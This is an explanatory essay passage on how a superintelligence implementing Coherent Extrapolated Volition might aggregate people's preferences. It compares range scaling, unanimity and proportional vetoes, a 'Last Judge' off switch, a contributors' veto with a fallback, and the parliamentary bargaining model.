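Range scaling is the simplest way to stop him, since any two opponents outvote him. But a case like Sophie's can also arise among people. Suppose a thousand residents can imagine both paradise and endless torture, and for each of them, losing their home would be a drop of a thousandth of that range. Another man cares only about having a statue where their houses stand, so the decision spans his whole range and his preference exactly balances those of all thousand residents. He can't impose his will on billions, as Bob can, but he has more say than seems fair.

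Range scaling also limits what an intense minority can achieve, because nobody can stake more than their whole range. The 10 per cent in Yudkowsky's example must still care 6 times as much as the 60 per cent, so they can't win if the issue takes up more than a sixth of each opponent's range. For 1 per cent against 99, the limit is about a hundredth.

A designer could instead keep variance scaling and cap each person's influence. Philosophers call someone with overwhelmingly strong preferences a utility monster, and Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors mention scaling such a person down as one possible use of their methods. If nobody could count for more than 20 times an ordinary opponent, 21 such opponents would outweigh Bob. But the cap would also limit how small a winning minority could be. If everyone else opposed it, the minority would need to make up more than one twenty-first of the population,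 or about 4.8 per cent.

The cap would also limit people with a better claim than Bob's. A woman whose illness makes nearly every environment agonising would also find very few outcomes bearable, so after scaling, her utilities would look much like his. If the machine shrinks the whole scale for both of them, it discounts her pain as well as his obsession. It could instead cut off utilities beyond a certain point, but then a year of torture and a century of it might count the same.

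Another option is to shorten the list of outcomes. With only a thousand, Bob's gap falls to about 32 and he can outvote at most 15 ordinary opponents. But someone must then decide which outcomes to leave out or treat as the same, and that person might erase a difference that matters a great deal to others.

If the machine rescales people's utilities for each menu, the old cycle can return. With two outcomes on the menu, everyone who isn't indifferent puts the same gap between them, so the decision becomes a majority vote. Range scaling chose the town when all three valley projects were available. Without the forest, which wasn't going to win, the observatory beats the town by two votes to one. The forest beats the observatory and the town beats the forest, which completes the cycle. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prove that every method of this kind can produce such cycles, and they prefer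 to scale once across all the decisions the machine might face. But that restores the long menu that benefits Bob. Some sensitivity to the menu may be unavoidable. Stuart Armstrong states in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that no scaling method can ignore irrelevant alternatives if it respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator.

Discounting muddled preferences, as Yudkowsky proposed, makes matters worse. Bob's preference isn't muddled at all, but ordinary people have mixed feelings, so the discount would reduce the weight of their preferences. Yudkowsky also gave extra weight to a settled philosophy. This makes sense as a guard against whims, but a fanatic's philosophy may be more settled than that of someone who sees merit on both sides.

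Another rule in the 2004 essay handles Bob better. Yudkowsky wrote that steering humanity into a narrow slice of its possible futures should require more consensus than steering it into a broad one, while avoiding a narrow slice should require less. He imagined an 80 per cent chance that humanity's far-future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought the machine should then stop people from destroying cheesecakes but shouldn't fill their lives with them. Bob wants the narrowest possible slice, so the rule would require almost universal agreement to give it to him. The woman with the illness would also be denied what she wants if the few futures she can bear are nearly as narrow a slice as Bob's.

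## What happens if minorities can veto outcomes?

Yudkowsky's rule about narrow futures stopped Bob by making it harder to impose an outcome than to prevent one. A veto takes this idea further by letting a person or group block an outcome, though not choose what replaces it. A minority that fears the majority has good reason to want a veto, but how well it protects them depends on how many outcomes they can block and what happens after they block them.

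### A bias towards "no"

The 2004 essay gave nobody a veto over outcomes, but its bias towards prevention was a milder form of the same protection. The further a machine extrapolates a person's wishes, the harder they become to predict and to explain to that person. Yudkowsky wanted these difficulties to weaken a request for action faster than they weakened a warning, as in his cheesecake example.

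Yudkowsky gave no figure for how much dissent should stop the machine. One critic of CEV imagined a minority of "deathists", who believe death is good for people. If the machine needs almost everyone's agreement, the deathists can prevent it from helping anyone live longer. If it needs much less, 99 per cent of people could agree to kill the other 1 per cent.

A defender replied that people would agree on non-interference more readily than on immortality, so anyone who wanted a longer life could have one. The critic doubted this, since many believers want to convert others by force and many people would want laws against self-modification. Non-interference would satisfy a deathist who only wants to refuse treatment, but not one who thinks nobody should escape death.

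The example also shows that "yes" and "no" depend partly on description, so a bias towards "no" protects whatever the designer counts as doing nothing. The bias favours the deathists if a machine that offers life extension is described as bringing about longer lives, but it favours the people who want to live if the machine is described as preventing deaths. Yudkowsky listed ageing among the background rules of the present world, and said he would prefer the opposite.

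Such a bias could also make the programmers' first guess permanent, as Yudkowsky came to fear. Suppose any 5 per cent of people can block a change, and 95 per cent want to raise that threshold to 10 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent can block that reform too. Yudkowsky therefore suggested that a majority that won strongly enough might be able to rewrite the starting rules entirely. That would end the deadlock, but the majority could also use this power to abolish the minority's protection.

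### A veto for each person

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known case for unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). When two people trade, both have to agree, so both presumably expect to gain. *The Essential James Buchanan* (Fraser Institute, 2023) explains how Buchanan applied the same logic to government. If everyone must consent to a decision, it should benefit everyone, whereas any weaker rule lets some people impose costs on others. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (reproduced by Econlib), Buchanan and Tullock compare a factory whose smoke soils a neighbour's laundry with a tax that pays for public services in another area, since both impose a cost on someone who never accepted it.

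Buchanan and Tullock didn't recommend unanimity for every decision, because reaching it takes a great deal of bargaining. As the required share of votes rises, each person is less likely to lose out to the others, but agreement becomes harder to reach. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* available on Econlib, they acknowledge that a dictator would be most efficient if the effort of bargaining were all that mattered. According to the Fraser Institute, Buchanan concluded that people would agree unanimously to a constitution that allowed later decisions to pass with less than unanimity.

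A superintelligence could search for acceptable compromises on behalf of eight billion people without making them negotiate, so one of the main arguments against unanimity would be much weaker. The superintelligence would still have to deal with people who reject every compromise because they prefer the default outcome.

The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard objected that unanimity supports the status quo, "whatever the status quo happens to be", in a passage quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*. As in the example of X's orchard in the valley, a person who prefers the default only has to refuse, while a person who wants a change has to satisfy everyone. One supporter of factory farming could keep every factory farm open if the default is the world as it is, and one opponent could keep them all closed if the default were a world without them.

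In Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock count a failure to act together as a cost when joint action would have removed a harm. But a person with a veto needn't take that cost into account, so they can, for example, block a cure without compensating the patients.

One might limit the veto to matters that require everyone's participation. Liberty Fund's *Buchanan’s Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes collective unanimity, under which everyone must authorise an action, from individual unanimity, under which any number of people who agree may go ahead. Individual unanimity would let people take life-extending treatment over the deathists' objections. It would also let the factory owner and a willing customer go ahead even though the smoke drifts over the neighbour's laundry. To protect the neighbour, someone has to decide which effects on others are serious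 enough to require consent.

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, propose a different improvement, in which a change needs a majority but any voter may veto it. Under ordinary unanimity, a committee member with a mild doubt has to either block the proposal or keep the doubt to herself. With a separate veto, she can vote no without blocking it, so the count reflects everyone's doubts. A member whom the change would harm can still stop it. The economists show that this rule is better for voters than commonly used unanimous rules. Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018) lists NATO and the South American trade bloc Mercosur among the organisations that could adopt it.

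CEV would gain less from the change than a committee would, because much of the benefit comes from combining voters' private information, which the machine would already have. In an earlier version of the paper, *Get Rid of Unanimity*, the aim is also to replace the status quo only with a Pareto improvement, so people who like the default would keep their advantage.

### When every action makes someone worse off

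One proposed safeguard for CEV would allow a superintelligence to choose only among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence. Thomas Cederborg argues that this might leave the machine with no permitted action at all, even though the rule seems modest because it would let the machine cure diseases and create wealth as long as nobody ended up worse off.

He imagines two people, Gregg and Jeff, who each believe that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics. They disagree about who the heretics are, and between them they condemn everyone. Both consider any AI that neglects this duty unacceptable, whatever else it does. If the AI improves anyone's life, Gregg or Jeff regards the world as worse, and if it punishes people, its victims are worse off. No personal benefit would persuade either man to tolerate an AI that neglects the duty. No outcome satisfies everyone, and a more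 intelligent AI would only discover this sooner.

It takes only one fanatic who insists that a particular man must suffer, and that man's refusal, to rule out every action. Economists don't usually run into this problem because they don't count a wish for heretics to burn as an objection to a tax reform, but under a strict Pareto rule it would count.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter replied that enmity doesn't usually prevent trade. He imagined nine heretics, one fanatic and a machine that could make twenty cakes. The fanatic gains a point for each cake he receives and loses one for each cake a heretic receives. If each heretic gets one cake and the fanatic gets eleven, the fanatic is two points better off and each heretic is one point better off. This is a Pareto improvement, but hardly a fair one. A rule that rewards people for dropping their objections also gives them a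 reason to make threats. Cederborg accepted that many fanatics would take such a deal, but his argument requires only one who would refuse.

The commenter also gave a 20 per cent chance that extrapolation would change the fanatic's mind, because heresy might mean little to someone who knew the truth about the universe. Cederborg replied that learning facts needn't alter what a person values most deeply. He also pointed out that extrapolation would have to change every such person, not just one. Nobody knows whether it would, and if it wouldn't, a rule that gives eight billion people a veto each is fragile.

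In another reply, the commenter proposed changing the default, so that each action is compared with what would happen if the AI were built but did nothing. Gregg objects to the existence of an AI that leaves heretics unpunished, and a world without superintelligence contains no such AI. Under the new default, the AI would exist in both cases, so its existence would no longer count against any action. The new default would also be realistic about the consequences of doing nothing, since the AI's builders or someone else would probably try again with another machine.

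Cederborg answered with a fanatic who doesn't regard a completely inactive AI as an agent. This fanatic wouldn't object to an AI that did nothing, but would blame it for neglecting its duty once it acted, even if it only baked a cake. The commenter found him much less convincing than the original fanatic, but accepted that if some people want others to suffer, there is very likely no Pareto improvement. Changing the default removes some objections, but people can care about almost anything, including who is in charge. If the rule ignores certain objections instead, it no longer gives everyone a veto.

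If vetoes block every action, the machine leaves the world to the default outcome. Doing nothing is safe only if that outcome is safe. People the machine could have cured will die, and someone may build a less cautious AI.

### A veto in proportion to numbers

An individual veto fails here because two people can block everything. In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller studied a procedure that gives each person only a limited veto. Each member of a group proposes one outcome, and the group adds the status quo to the list. The members then take turns striking out one outcome each, leaving one. Nobody ends up with their least favourite outcome, and anyone can strike out the status quo. But the result may depend on who goes first, and the procedure needs exactly one more outcome than there are voters.

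In *Voting by Simultaneous Vetoes*, Kirneva and Núñez (2021) have everyone submit their vetoes at once instead of in turn. They show that voters who know one another's preferences would, in equilibrium, avoid vetoing the same outcome twice, though more than one result is possible.

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin extended the idea to groups of any size. Under his proportional veto, a group with a given share of the voters can block roughly that share of the outcomes. With n voters and m outcomes, a group of t voters can block

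⌈mt/n⌉ − 1

outcomes, where the brackets mean "round up to a whole number".

Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give an example with a hundred people and three outcomes. Sixty people rank them a, b, c, and forty rank them b, c, a. To find how many outcomes a group can block, multiply the number of outcomes by the group's share of the people, round up, and subtract one. This gives 1.2 for the forty and 1.8 for the sixty before rounding, so each group can block one outcome. The forty block a and the sixty block c, which leaves b, although a majority would have chosen a. Ianovski and Kondratev think b makes sense as a meeting time or as the settlement of an armed conflict, where a might leave forty people ready to go on fighting. As president, b would face constant opposition from the sixty.

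A group can also combine its members' vetoes when they dislike different outcomes. It blocks an outcome if all its members prefer every outcome in some set to it, and the group has enough vetoes to eliminate everything outside that set. The outcomes that no group can block form the proportional veto core. Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one outcome when the list of outcomes is finite.

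This removes the deadlock that Gregg and Jeff caused. As two people among eight billion, they could block at most about one outcome in four billion. Bob, who cared about only one outcome, couldn't impose it either, because everyone else together would hold nearly all the vetoes. The default outcome also loses its special status, so people can block it like any other.

The core may still be large. Ianovski and Kondratev show that when many voters rank a fixed number of outcomes at random, the core contains about half of the outcomes on average. One way to choose an outcome from the core is veto by consumption, in which voters all "eat" their least favourite remaining outcome at the same speed, and the last outcome left wins. In the example, the sixty finish c when the forty have eaten two thirds of a. The sixty then start on b, but half of b is left when the forty finish a, so b wins.

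*Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation* (Kondratev and Ianovski, 2024) cites studies that applied the proportional veto to real planning decisions, comparing sites for a wind farm and methods of disposing of spent nuclear fuel. Planners in such cases have a short list of options, which a superintelligence would not have.

### How many outcomes are there?

Suppose the supporters of a in the example list ten versions of it that differ only in paint colour. There are now twelve outcomes. The forty can block four of them, which leaves at least six versions of a. The sixty can block seven, including b and c. Some version of a will therefore win, so the majority now gets its way, even though nobody's view of a, b or c has changed.

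Adding an outcome that nobody wants can also change the result. In an example from Kondratev and Ianovski, five voters choose among six outcomes, and only one is in the core. Adding a seventh outcome that all five voters rank last expands the core to three. Two of these had been excluded because each was one voter's last choice, but those voters now use their only vetoes on the seventh outcome.

This could be disastrous for a threatened minority. Suppose there are 100 people and 1,000 possible futures, and 51 of the people prefer every future in which the other 49 suffer to every future in which they don't. The 49 have the opposite preference. Under Moulin's formula, the 49 can block 489 futures and the 51 can block 509.

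- If the list contains 489 harmful futures or fewer, the 49 can block them all and are safe.
- If it contains 491 or more, the 51 can block all the harmless ones, and the harm is certain.

If 99 people want to hurt one person, that person can block only nine futures and has no protection if the list contains eleven or more harmful ones. A superintelligence could invent endless variations on a cruelty or on a harmless world. The number of each depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities.

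*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with text. It aims to improve on the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts statements intended to express a group's common ground and chooses among them with the Schulze method, a majoritarian voting rule. A proportional veto would protect minorities better, but it requires counting the alternatives, and there is no sensible way to count all the statements a language model could write.

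A probability distribution can replace the count of statements. The weight of a set of statements is then the probability that a chosen process produces one of them. A group with 30 per cent of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer every statement in some set whose weight is more than 70 per cent plus a small margin, ε. The margin is necessary because an infinite list might have no best option, as when everyone prefers the second statement to the first, the third to the second, and so on forever.

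In one example, a language model produces a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and insults a minority the rest of the time. A minority can block the insult if its share of the voters is slightly more than 1 per cent plus the margin. Under the Schulze method, a slight majority that preferred the insult could make it win.

To find an acceptable statement, the language model generates a batch of statements, and a computer picks a voter at random and deletes that voter's least favourite. It repeats this with another random voter until one statement remains. The number of statements required depends on the margin and the desired confidence, but not on the size of the population. With a margin of 10 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, the method requires about 10,800 statements.

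Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on simulated Americans. They started with 815 adult characters, each with a detailed description, and six political topics. For each topic they ran ten trials with 100 characters. A language model wrote one statement from each character's point of view and ranked all 100 statements as each character would. Four times per trial, the researchers drew 20 characters and 20 statements at random and used each of several voting rules to choose a statement from that sample.

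They then checked each winner against all 100 characters and all 100 statements. Their measure, the critical ε, is the smallest margin at which no group can block the winner. Zero is the best possible score. The averages for three of the topics, as percentages, were:

| Rule | Abortion | Healthcare | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Borda (points for each place in a ranking) | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
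| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Instant runoff | 2.03 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Plurality (most first places) | 8.65 | 1.58 | 1.42 |
| Statement chosen at random | 6.09 | 0.82 | 1.08 |

Veto by consumption, which was designed for this purpose, did best as expected, and came close to zero with a sample of 20. Plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics. Both the opinions and the rankings came from a language model, so the experiment can't show how real people would react. But the researchers found the same order among the rules on real preference data.

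They also asked a language model to write compromise statements. These scored well with the general mix of characters but much worse when all the voters were conservatives. On abortion, the statements' critical ε was 27.75 per cent when the model was given only the topic and 10.65 per cent when it was given descriptions of the sampled voters, compared with 0.13 per cent for veto by consumption. A model's compromise statements are therefore a poor substitute for asking the people concerned.

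For CEV, the difficulty is choosing the distribution. Weighting every possibility equally can give absurd results. Chooi and colleagues imagine a hundred voters choosing a number between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them like only 0, and one likes only 1. A uniform distribution gives both numbers zero weight, so voters might veto both, depending on how the rule breaks ties. The researchers say that the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters. One option is to have a randomly chosen person supply each proposal, as in their experiment.

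This rule wouldn't reliably protect the 49 per cent, although it seems fair. If everyone in the hostile majority proposes a harmful future and everyone else proposes a harmless one, harmful futures make up 51 per cent of the distribution. With a margin below 2 percentage points, the majority can then block every harmless future and get its way, as it would under majority rule. But Cederborg's majority only thinks the harm would be "sort of nice", so its members might not all think to propose it. If one in ten did, harmful futures would make up about 5 per cent of the distribution, and the 49 per cent could block them all.

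## Who could reject the final result as a whole?

The vetoes described so far strike out particular outcomes while the machine is still choosing. A designer could instead let the machine settle on one future, by any aggregation rule, and then let someone accept or reject it. This avoids the counting problem in the proportional veto, because the number of variations on a cruelty in the list doesn't matter if the judge looks only at the winner. But the judge's power is cruder, because the judge can stop a cruelty only by giving up everything else in that future, including any cures. A group that can block single outcomes may be able to remove the cruel futures and keep the good ones.

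### The Last Judge

In 2004, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if CEV worked as designed and hurt people anyway. The programmers could look at the predicted outcome before starting the machine. Or they could appoint a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded, to look at it and return a single bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop.

Yudkowsky was uneasy about this because it would give people in the past a veto over the future. Americans of 1800 who saw their country in 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended. But he thought that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He was certain that something about a much better future would horrify people today.

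If he was right, the judge's horror is only weak evidence that the future is bad. Suppose the programmers are 80 per cent confident that CEV has produced a good future, and that the judge would be horrified by every bad future and by nine in ten good ones. If the judge is horrified, the programmers' confidence should fall only to about 78 per cent. The judge therefore has to tell moral progress from disaster, which may be very hard. For example, in Yudkowsky's case of the infants who never become human, the judge must weigh weeping parents against wise-sounding philosophical justifications.

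Refusing to look at the result is dangerous too. Arbital describes ancient Greeks who build a CEV machine, peek at the result, and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in combat. They would be tempted to override it, which would defeat the purpose of building the machine. But if they avoid that temptation by not looking, and have made a technical error, the machine may turn their world into paperclips.

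The single bit lets the judge stop a catastrophe without telling the programmers anything that would help them adjust the future to their own taste. But after a veto, the programmers would have to repair the machine without knowing what was wrong with it. Arbital suggests that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. That would keep the secret and discourage frivolous vetoes, but it would also give the judge a strong reason to approve the result, since a veto would be fatal.

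Nobody could inspect a whole future, so the judge would depend on the machine to pick out the parts that matter. A machine with a mistaken model of human values might pick the wrong ones.

Yudkowsky thought the programmers had no right to tinker with a running CEV but could always decline to start it. He summed up this position as "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He also thought that declining would leave humanity no worse off than before, which is true only if the default outcome is safe.

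After a refusal, the programmers could try another starting point, such as an idealised generic human with a push towards altruism. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries. Choosing one option from three conveys log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, and he was willing to give the programmers that much influence over the future. Choosing from sixteen conveys 4 bits, and he thought anyone who needed that many tries should rethink the whole strategy. The limit matters because repeated refusals would let the programmers steer the outcome as well as stop it. If one draft in sixteen happened to favour the programmers in some way, they would have an 18 per cent chance of seeing such a draft in three independent tries, and a 64 per cent chance in sixteen.

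### When nine people in ten are selfish

The "selfish bastards" problem, described on Arbital, is a harsher version of Yudkowsky's worry that only 20 per cent of people might be nice. In this version, 90 per cent of extrapolated humanity would accept a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. The other 10 per cent, including the machine's sponsors, are horrified.

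If the machine added up strengths of preference, the minority could win by caring more than nine times as much per person. The scenario rules this out because each member of the majority enjoys being a "God-Emperor" so much that the minority loses even under the parliamentary model, in which delegates bargain on everyone's behalf. The sponsors also can't blame a faulty extrapolation, because every reasonable method gives the same answer.

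Arbital argues that the sponsors' usual reasons for sharing control no longer apply in that case. Fairness to the 90 per cent conflicts with fairness to the artificial people. The sponsors wouldn't be betraying their supporters, since the 90 per cent neither supported the project nor had to permit it. They also couldn't defer to CEV as a wiser judge, because their own extrapolated volitions would condemn its decision.

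Any losing minority could say that last part about itself. This case differs from an ordinary complaint about losing because the majority's plan has victims outside the electorate.

### From a donors' veto to the fallback

Yudkowsky looked for something less drastic than the sponsors taking over the world, or peeking at the result and interfering. In a 2010 online discussion, someone said they weren't confident that they or the people they cared about would survive a CEV of all humanity. He replied that he had been looking favourably on a veto for the Singularity Institute's donors. Their combined extrapolated volition could reject the whole process once, but would have no other control over it.

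He suggested weighting the donors by the percentage of income they gave, or by some other measure of effort. A person who gave $2,000 out of $20,000 would then count twice as much as one who gave $50,000 out of $1 million. Another commenter asked whether this would reward people for lowering their incomes.

Arbital describes a fuller procedure:

1. The machine extrapolates the volitions of everyone on Earth and combines them, as though nobody were going to check the result.
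2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution. Their combined volition votes yes or no on everyone's CEV. If the vote is yes, the machine carries out everyone's CEV.
3. If the vote is no, the machine extrapolates everyone again. This time it discards any part of the extrapolation that, given unchecked power, would act alone and without concern for others. The result is the fallback.
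4. The contributors' combined volition votes on the fallback, and the machine carries it out if the vote is yes.
5. If the vote is no again, the machine shuts down safely. The people involved then think again, or follow a course they have already agreed on.

No living person sees the result, so nobody is tempted to tamper with it. Unlike the Americans of 1800, the voters have also been extrapolated, along with everyone else in the calculation, so they should have outgrown some of their prejudices.

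The machine has to delete any concern about the check from everyone's extrapolated minds in the first step, because a veto can change the result even if nobody uses it. Suppose the selfish majority wants cruelty at level 100, and the contributors would reject anything above 20. If the majority doesn't know about the check, it asks for 100, the contributors reject that, and the machine moves on to the fallback. If the majority does know, it asks for 20 and gets it. Yudkowsky said in 2010 that CEV would need an amendment to stop it from trying to sneak just over the barrier.

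The same knowledge could give the contributors too much power. If everyone else shaped their wishes to win the contributors' approval, the contributors would influence every detail of the future, even though they officially cast only one vote.

The machine must also keep the contributors from voting strategically. Suppose they value everyone's CEV at 60 and the fallback at 80, and consider anything below 20 too horrible to allow. If they voted strategically, they would reject a decent future to get the fallback. Arbital proposes that they judge only whether the result is too horrible in itself, so they should accept everyone's CEV.

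Extrapolation is meant to add knowledge, but these deletions make the machine ignore people's concerns about a true and important fact. If someone objected on principle to letting the sponsors judge everyone else, the machine would delete that objection along with the tactical ones.

### The contributors' privilege

A contributor has influence through both a share in everyone's CEV and a share in the vote on it. Arbital suggests measuring contributions by some mix of what people did, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did relative to what they could have done. How a billionaire's donation ranks against a programmer's unpaid work in the evenings would depend on the measure.

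The worried minority in Arbital's example includes a woman whose only role was to decide not to oppose the project. If that counts as a contribution, most of humanity may qualify as contributors, and the selfish majority would be checking itself. If it counts only for people who could have stopped the project, the check favours those who already have power. The contributors may also disagree about what is too horrible, so they need a rule for combining their views into a single vote.

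The procedure protects the artificial people because the scenario assumes that the contributors are kind. In 2004 Yudkowsky imagined brilliant, cautious al-Qaeda programmers who feared ruining humanity's future, and he said he would sternly warn them against checking that everyone ended up following Islam. Under the later procedure, those programmers' extrapolated volitions would vote on the result. Reflection might have made them kinder by then, but it would be odd to count on that, because the scenario supposes that reflection failed to make 90 per cent of humanity kinder.

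Limiting the contributors to a yes-or-no vote reduces the damage they can do. If they were selfish and the rest of humanity was decent, they couldn't vote to enslave everyone else. The worst they could do within the procedure is refuse both results and shut the machine down, but they would still have the knowledge and equipment to build another.

The fallback gives the contributors somewhat more than an off switch, because a refusal leads to a second future with a different electorate. Arbital defends the change of electorate as "poetic justice". If someone thinks it acceptable to seize power and ignore everyone else, they can hardly complain when the contributors use their own power to exclude that part of them. The defence of the final shutdown is that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built. Someone who would never seize power could still object that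 the contributors deserve no special vote, and neither argument addresses that objection.

The fallback also may not solve the problem that prompted it. The filter removes people who wouldn't care about "others", so its effect depends on who counts as "others". Suppose a man would consult every living human before using his power, but thinks artificial people don't matter. If "others" means living humans, he passes the filter, and the fallback may permit the same cruelty as before. In that case the contributors would reject it and the machine would shut down. If "others" includes artificial people, the filter removes him, but then the designer has decided in advance the question on which humanity disagreed. The designer faces the same choice about animals.

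The order of the drafts matters too, because the contributors must accept the first one that isn't too horrible. Arbital asks why the machine shouldn't first try a version that extrapolates animals and let the contributors reject it if necessary. One of its answers is that animals aren't sponsoring the project or allowing it to go ahead, and aren't likely to get angry about being left out. That explains why a designer might not need to include animals, but it doesn't show that starting with humans alone is fairer to them.

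### What a single bit cannot correct

Even an excellent judge can only accept or reject a mostly good future, not repair it. Suppose the machine must settle twenty moral questions and has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each one right. It will get all twenty right only about 36 per cent of the time. A judge who insists on perfection will therefore reject almost two futures in three, while one who allows a single error may be allowing the torture of a small group. The contributors' extrapolated volitions would face the same choice.

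Thomas Cederborg argues more broadly in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that such a judge doesn't remove the need to work out beforehand whether the goal is a good one. The switch might fail. Reckless people might remove it because they are sure their goal is correct. Sensible people might also disable it. If it kept stopping the launch, they could reasonably suspect a fault, and they might take the risk because a rival team was about to launch something they knew to be terrible.

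Cederborg also describes a case in which the switch works perfectly but doesn't help. The designers want to extrapolate a man called Steve and give the resulting mind a veto. They have a mistaken idea of what a human mind is, so they extrapolate something that depends on Steve's neurons but isn't Steve. The resulting mind understands the mistake. Because it knows it didn't come from a human, it feels uncomfortable blocking anything humans have started, so it approves the launch. The real Steve doesn't see the flaw in the goal, or he wouldn't have joined the project. The AI has no reason to object either, because its goal comes from the designers' definitions, including their mistakes.

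This story is far-fetched, but it illustrates a more ordinary weakness. If the machine uses the same method to extrapolate the judge and to work out what humanity wants, one error can corrupt both. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the method is badly flawed. A check that catches nine in ten such flaws would cut the risk of launching with a bad flaw to 1 per cent. If the flaw also stops the check from detecting it, the risk stays at 10 per cent. The contributors' vote has this weakness, while a living Last Judge avoids it but is more likely to mistake progress for something horrible.

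A designer might require the extrapolated person to approve of the extrapolation method, a plausible safeguard that could make the problem worse. Yudkowsky wanted something similar when he said that people should be extrapolated as they wish to be. Cederborg imagines Dave, a possible result of extrapolation who approves of any method that produces Dave. The requirement favours minds like Dave's and excludes any mind that sees a flaw in the method, even though that mind would be the most useful judge if the AI's goal has the same flaw.

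Cederborg doesn't oppose having a judge. He compares it to a seatbelt, which helps a sane driver but endangers one who thinks it makes every crash harmless. He adds that brakes can let a driver avoid a crash and go on to somewhere worse. Similarly, a judge who stops every technical failure gives the designers more chances to achieve their goal. If that goal is to do what humanity wants, and humanity wants something dreadful done to one man, he might have been better off if an earlier attempt had failed.

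Someone therefore has to look for such flaws before the launch. In *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, Cederborg and Chi call this work extremely neglected and say they knew of no research project dedicated to it. They doubt that designers can safely leave it to more capable successors. People with enhanced intelligence might be good at giving an AI a chosen goal but not at judging that goal, and it might be hard to build a sufficiently helpful AI assistant without already setting part of the goal by accident.

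## What happens if everyone's delegates bargain?

A judge can only accept or reject a finished future. If people could bargain over it instead, each could concede what matters little to them in return for what matters most. Yudkowsky adopted such a scheme, the parliamentary model, for CEV. Delegates bargain before voting, and they have votes in proportion to the people they represent. This can protect a small group from an indifferent majority without measuring everyone's preferences on a shared scale. But in its published form, the model also gives more power to people who want to do more harm.

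### A parliament for one person

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) designed the model in *Moral uncertainty* for one person who doesn't know which moral theory is correct. Suppose an action adds 5 units to the world's total happiness but lowers the average by 2. Someone unsure whether the correct theory values total or average happiness has no obvious way to weigh the gain of 5 against the loss of 2.

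Bostrom, who was working on the problem with Toby Ord, suggested that a person unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on different issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone who thinks egoism is 90 per cent likely to be right and total utilitarianism 10 per cent would live mostly for himself, but might donate part of his income to research on existential risks. Bostrom called the model a metaphor and admitted that it left much unspecified.

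*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) filled in some of the details. Its example is Kira, who is ordering dinner. She would most enjoy the pork pie, then the linguine with clams, then the lentil curry. She gives a 40 per cent chance to the view that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent to the view that pigs matter but clams hardly do, 10 per cent to the view that all animals matter, and 20 per cent to the view that eating pork is always wrong.

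If Kira followed her most probable moral theory, she would eat the pork pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible (at 50 per cent), she would eat the clam linguine. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the lentil curry, because none of its hundred delegates strongly objects to it, while sixty strongly object to the pie and ten to the linguine.

### Trading votes

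For CEV, the delegates represent people instead of theories. In Arbital's account, animal-rights activists wouldn't need to seize control of CEV to protect animals, because they could use most of their influence on that one issue.

In an invented example, ten people in a hundred care mostly about protecting farm animals, which is worth 100 points to each of them. The other ninety would slightly prefer cheap meat, which is worth 2 points to each. The ninety also want to build cities on the Moon, which is worth 50 points to each, while the ten would mildly prefer to leave it alone, which is worth 5 points to each.

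Under majority rule, the ninety win both votes and have no reason to bargain. Suppose instead that a lottery decides each vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Without a deal, the ninety have a 90 per cent chance of winning each vote, so each of them expects 46.8 points, while each of the ten expects 10.5. Both groups do better if they trade votes, so that everyone votes to protect the animals and build the cities. Each of the ninety then gets 50 points and each of the ten gets 100.

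Everyone gains from this deal, and nobody had to compare one group's points with the other's. Each delegate only had to know which trades their own side would accept. The ten do have to trade their votes on the Moon for the animals' protection. Arbital describes this as reasonable, because people who don't care about animals might think it unfair to build the protection in without asking for anything in return.

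The lottery gives the ninety a reason to trade, but a real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost everybody hates. Bostrom therefore proposed deceiving the delegates. They bargain and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord point out that politicians in a real parliament would soon notice the deception, whereas the designer of an imaginary parliament can stipulate that the delegates don't know.

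A commenter on Bostrom's proposal pointed out that this trick can backfire. Suppose that ninety of a hundred delegates are split into ten groups of nine, each wanting a slightly different version of a decent future, while the other ten delegates all want the same terrible one. Because the ninety believe in the lottery, they think the terrible future has a 10 per cent chance whether or not they unite behind one version. So each group votes for its own version, and the terrible future wins with ten votes, against nine for each decent one.

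Another commenter suggested letting delegates vote for a mixture, such as an equal chance of each decent version. That would defeat the terrible future if all ninety voted for it, but they would have no reason to, because they mistakenly believe the mixture gives them the same prospects as voting separately. A designer would have to tell them to unite whenever doing so would not worsen their prospects. The problem could be severe in CEV, since few of eight billion people would agree on every detail of the future.

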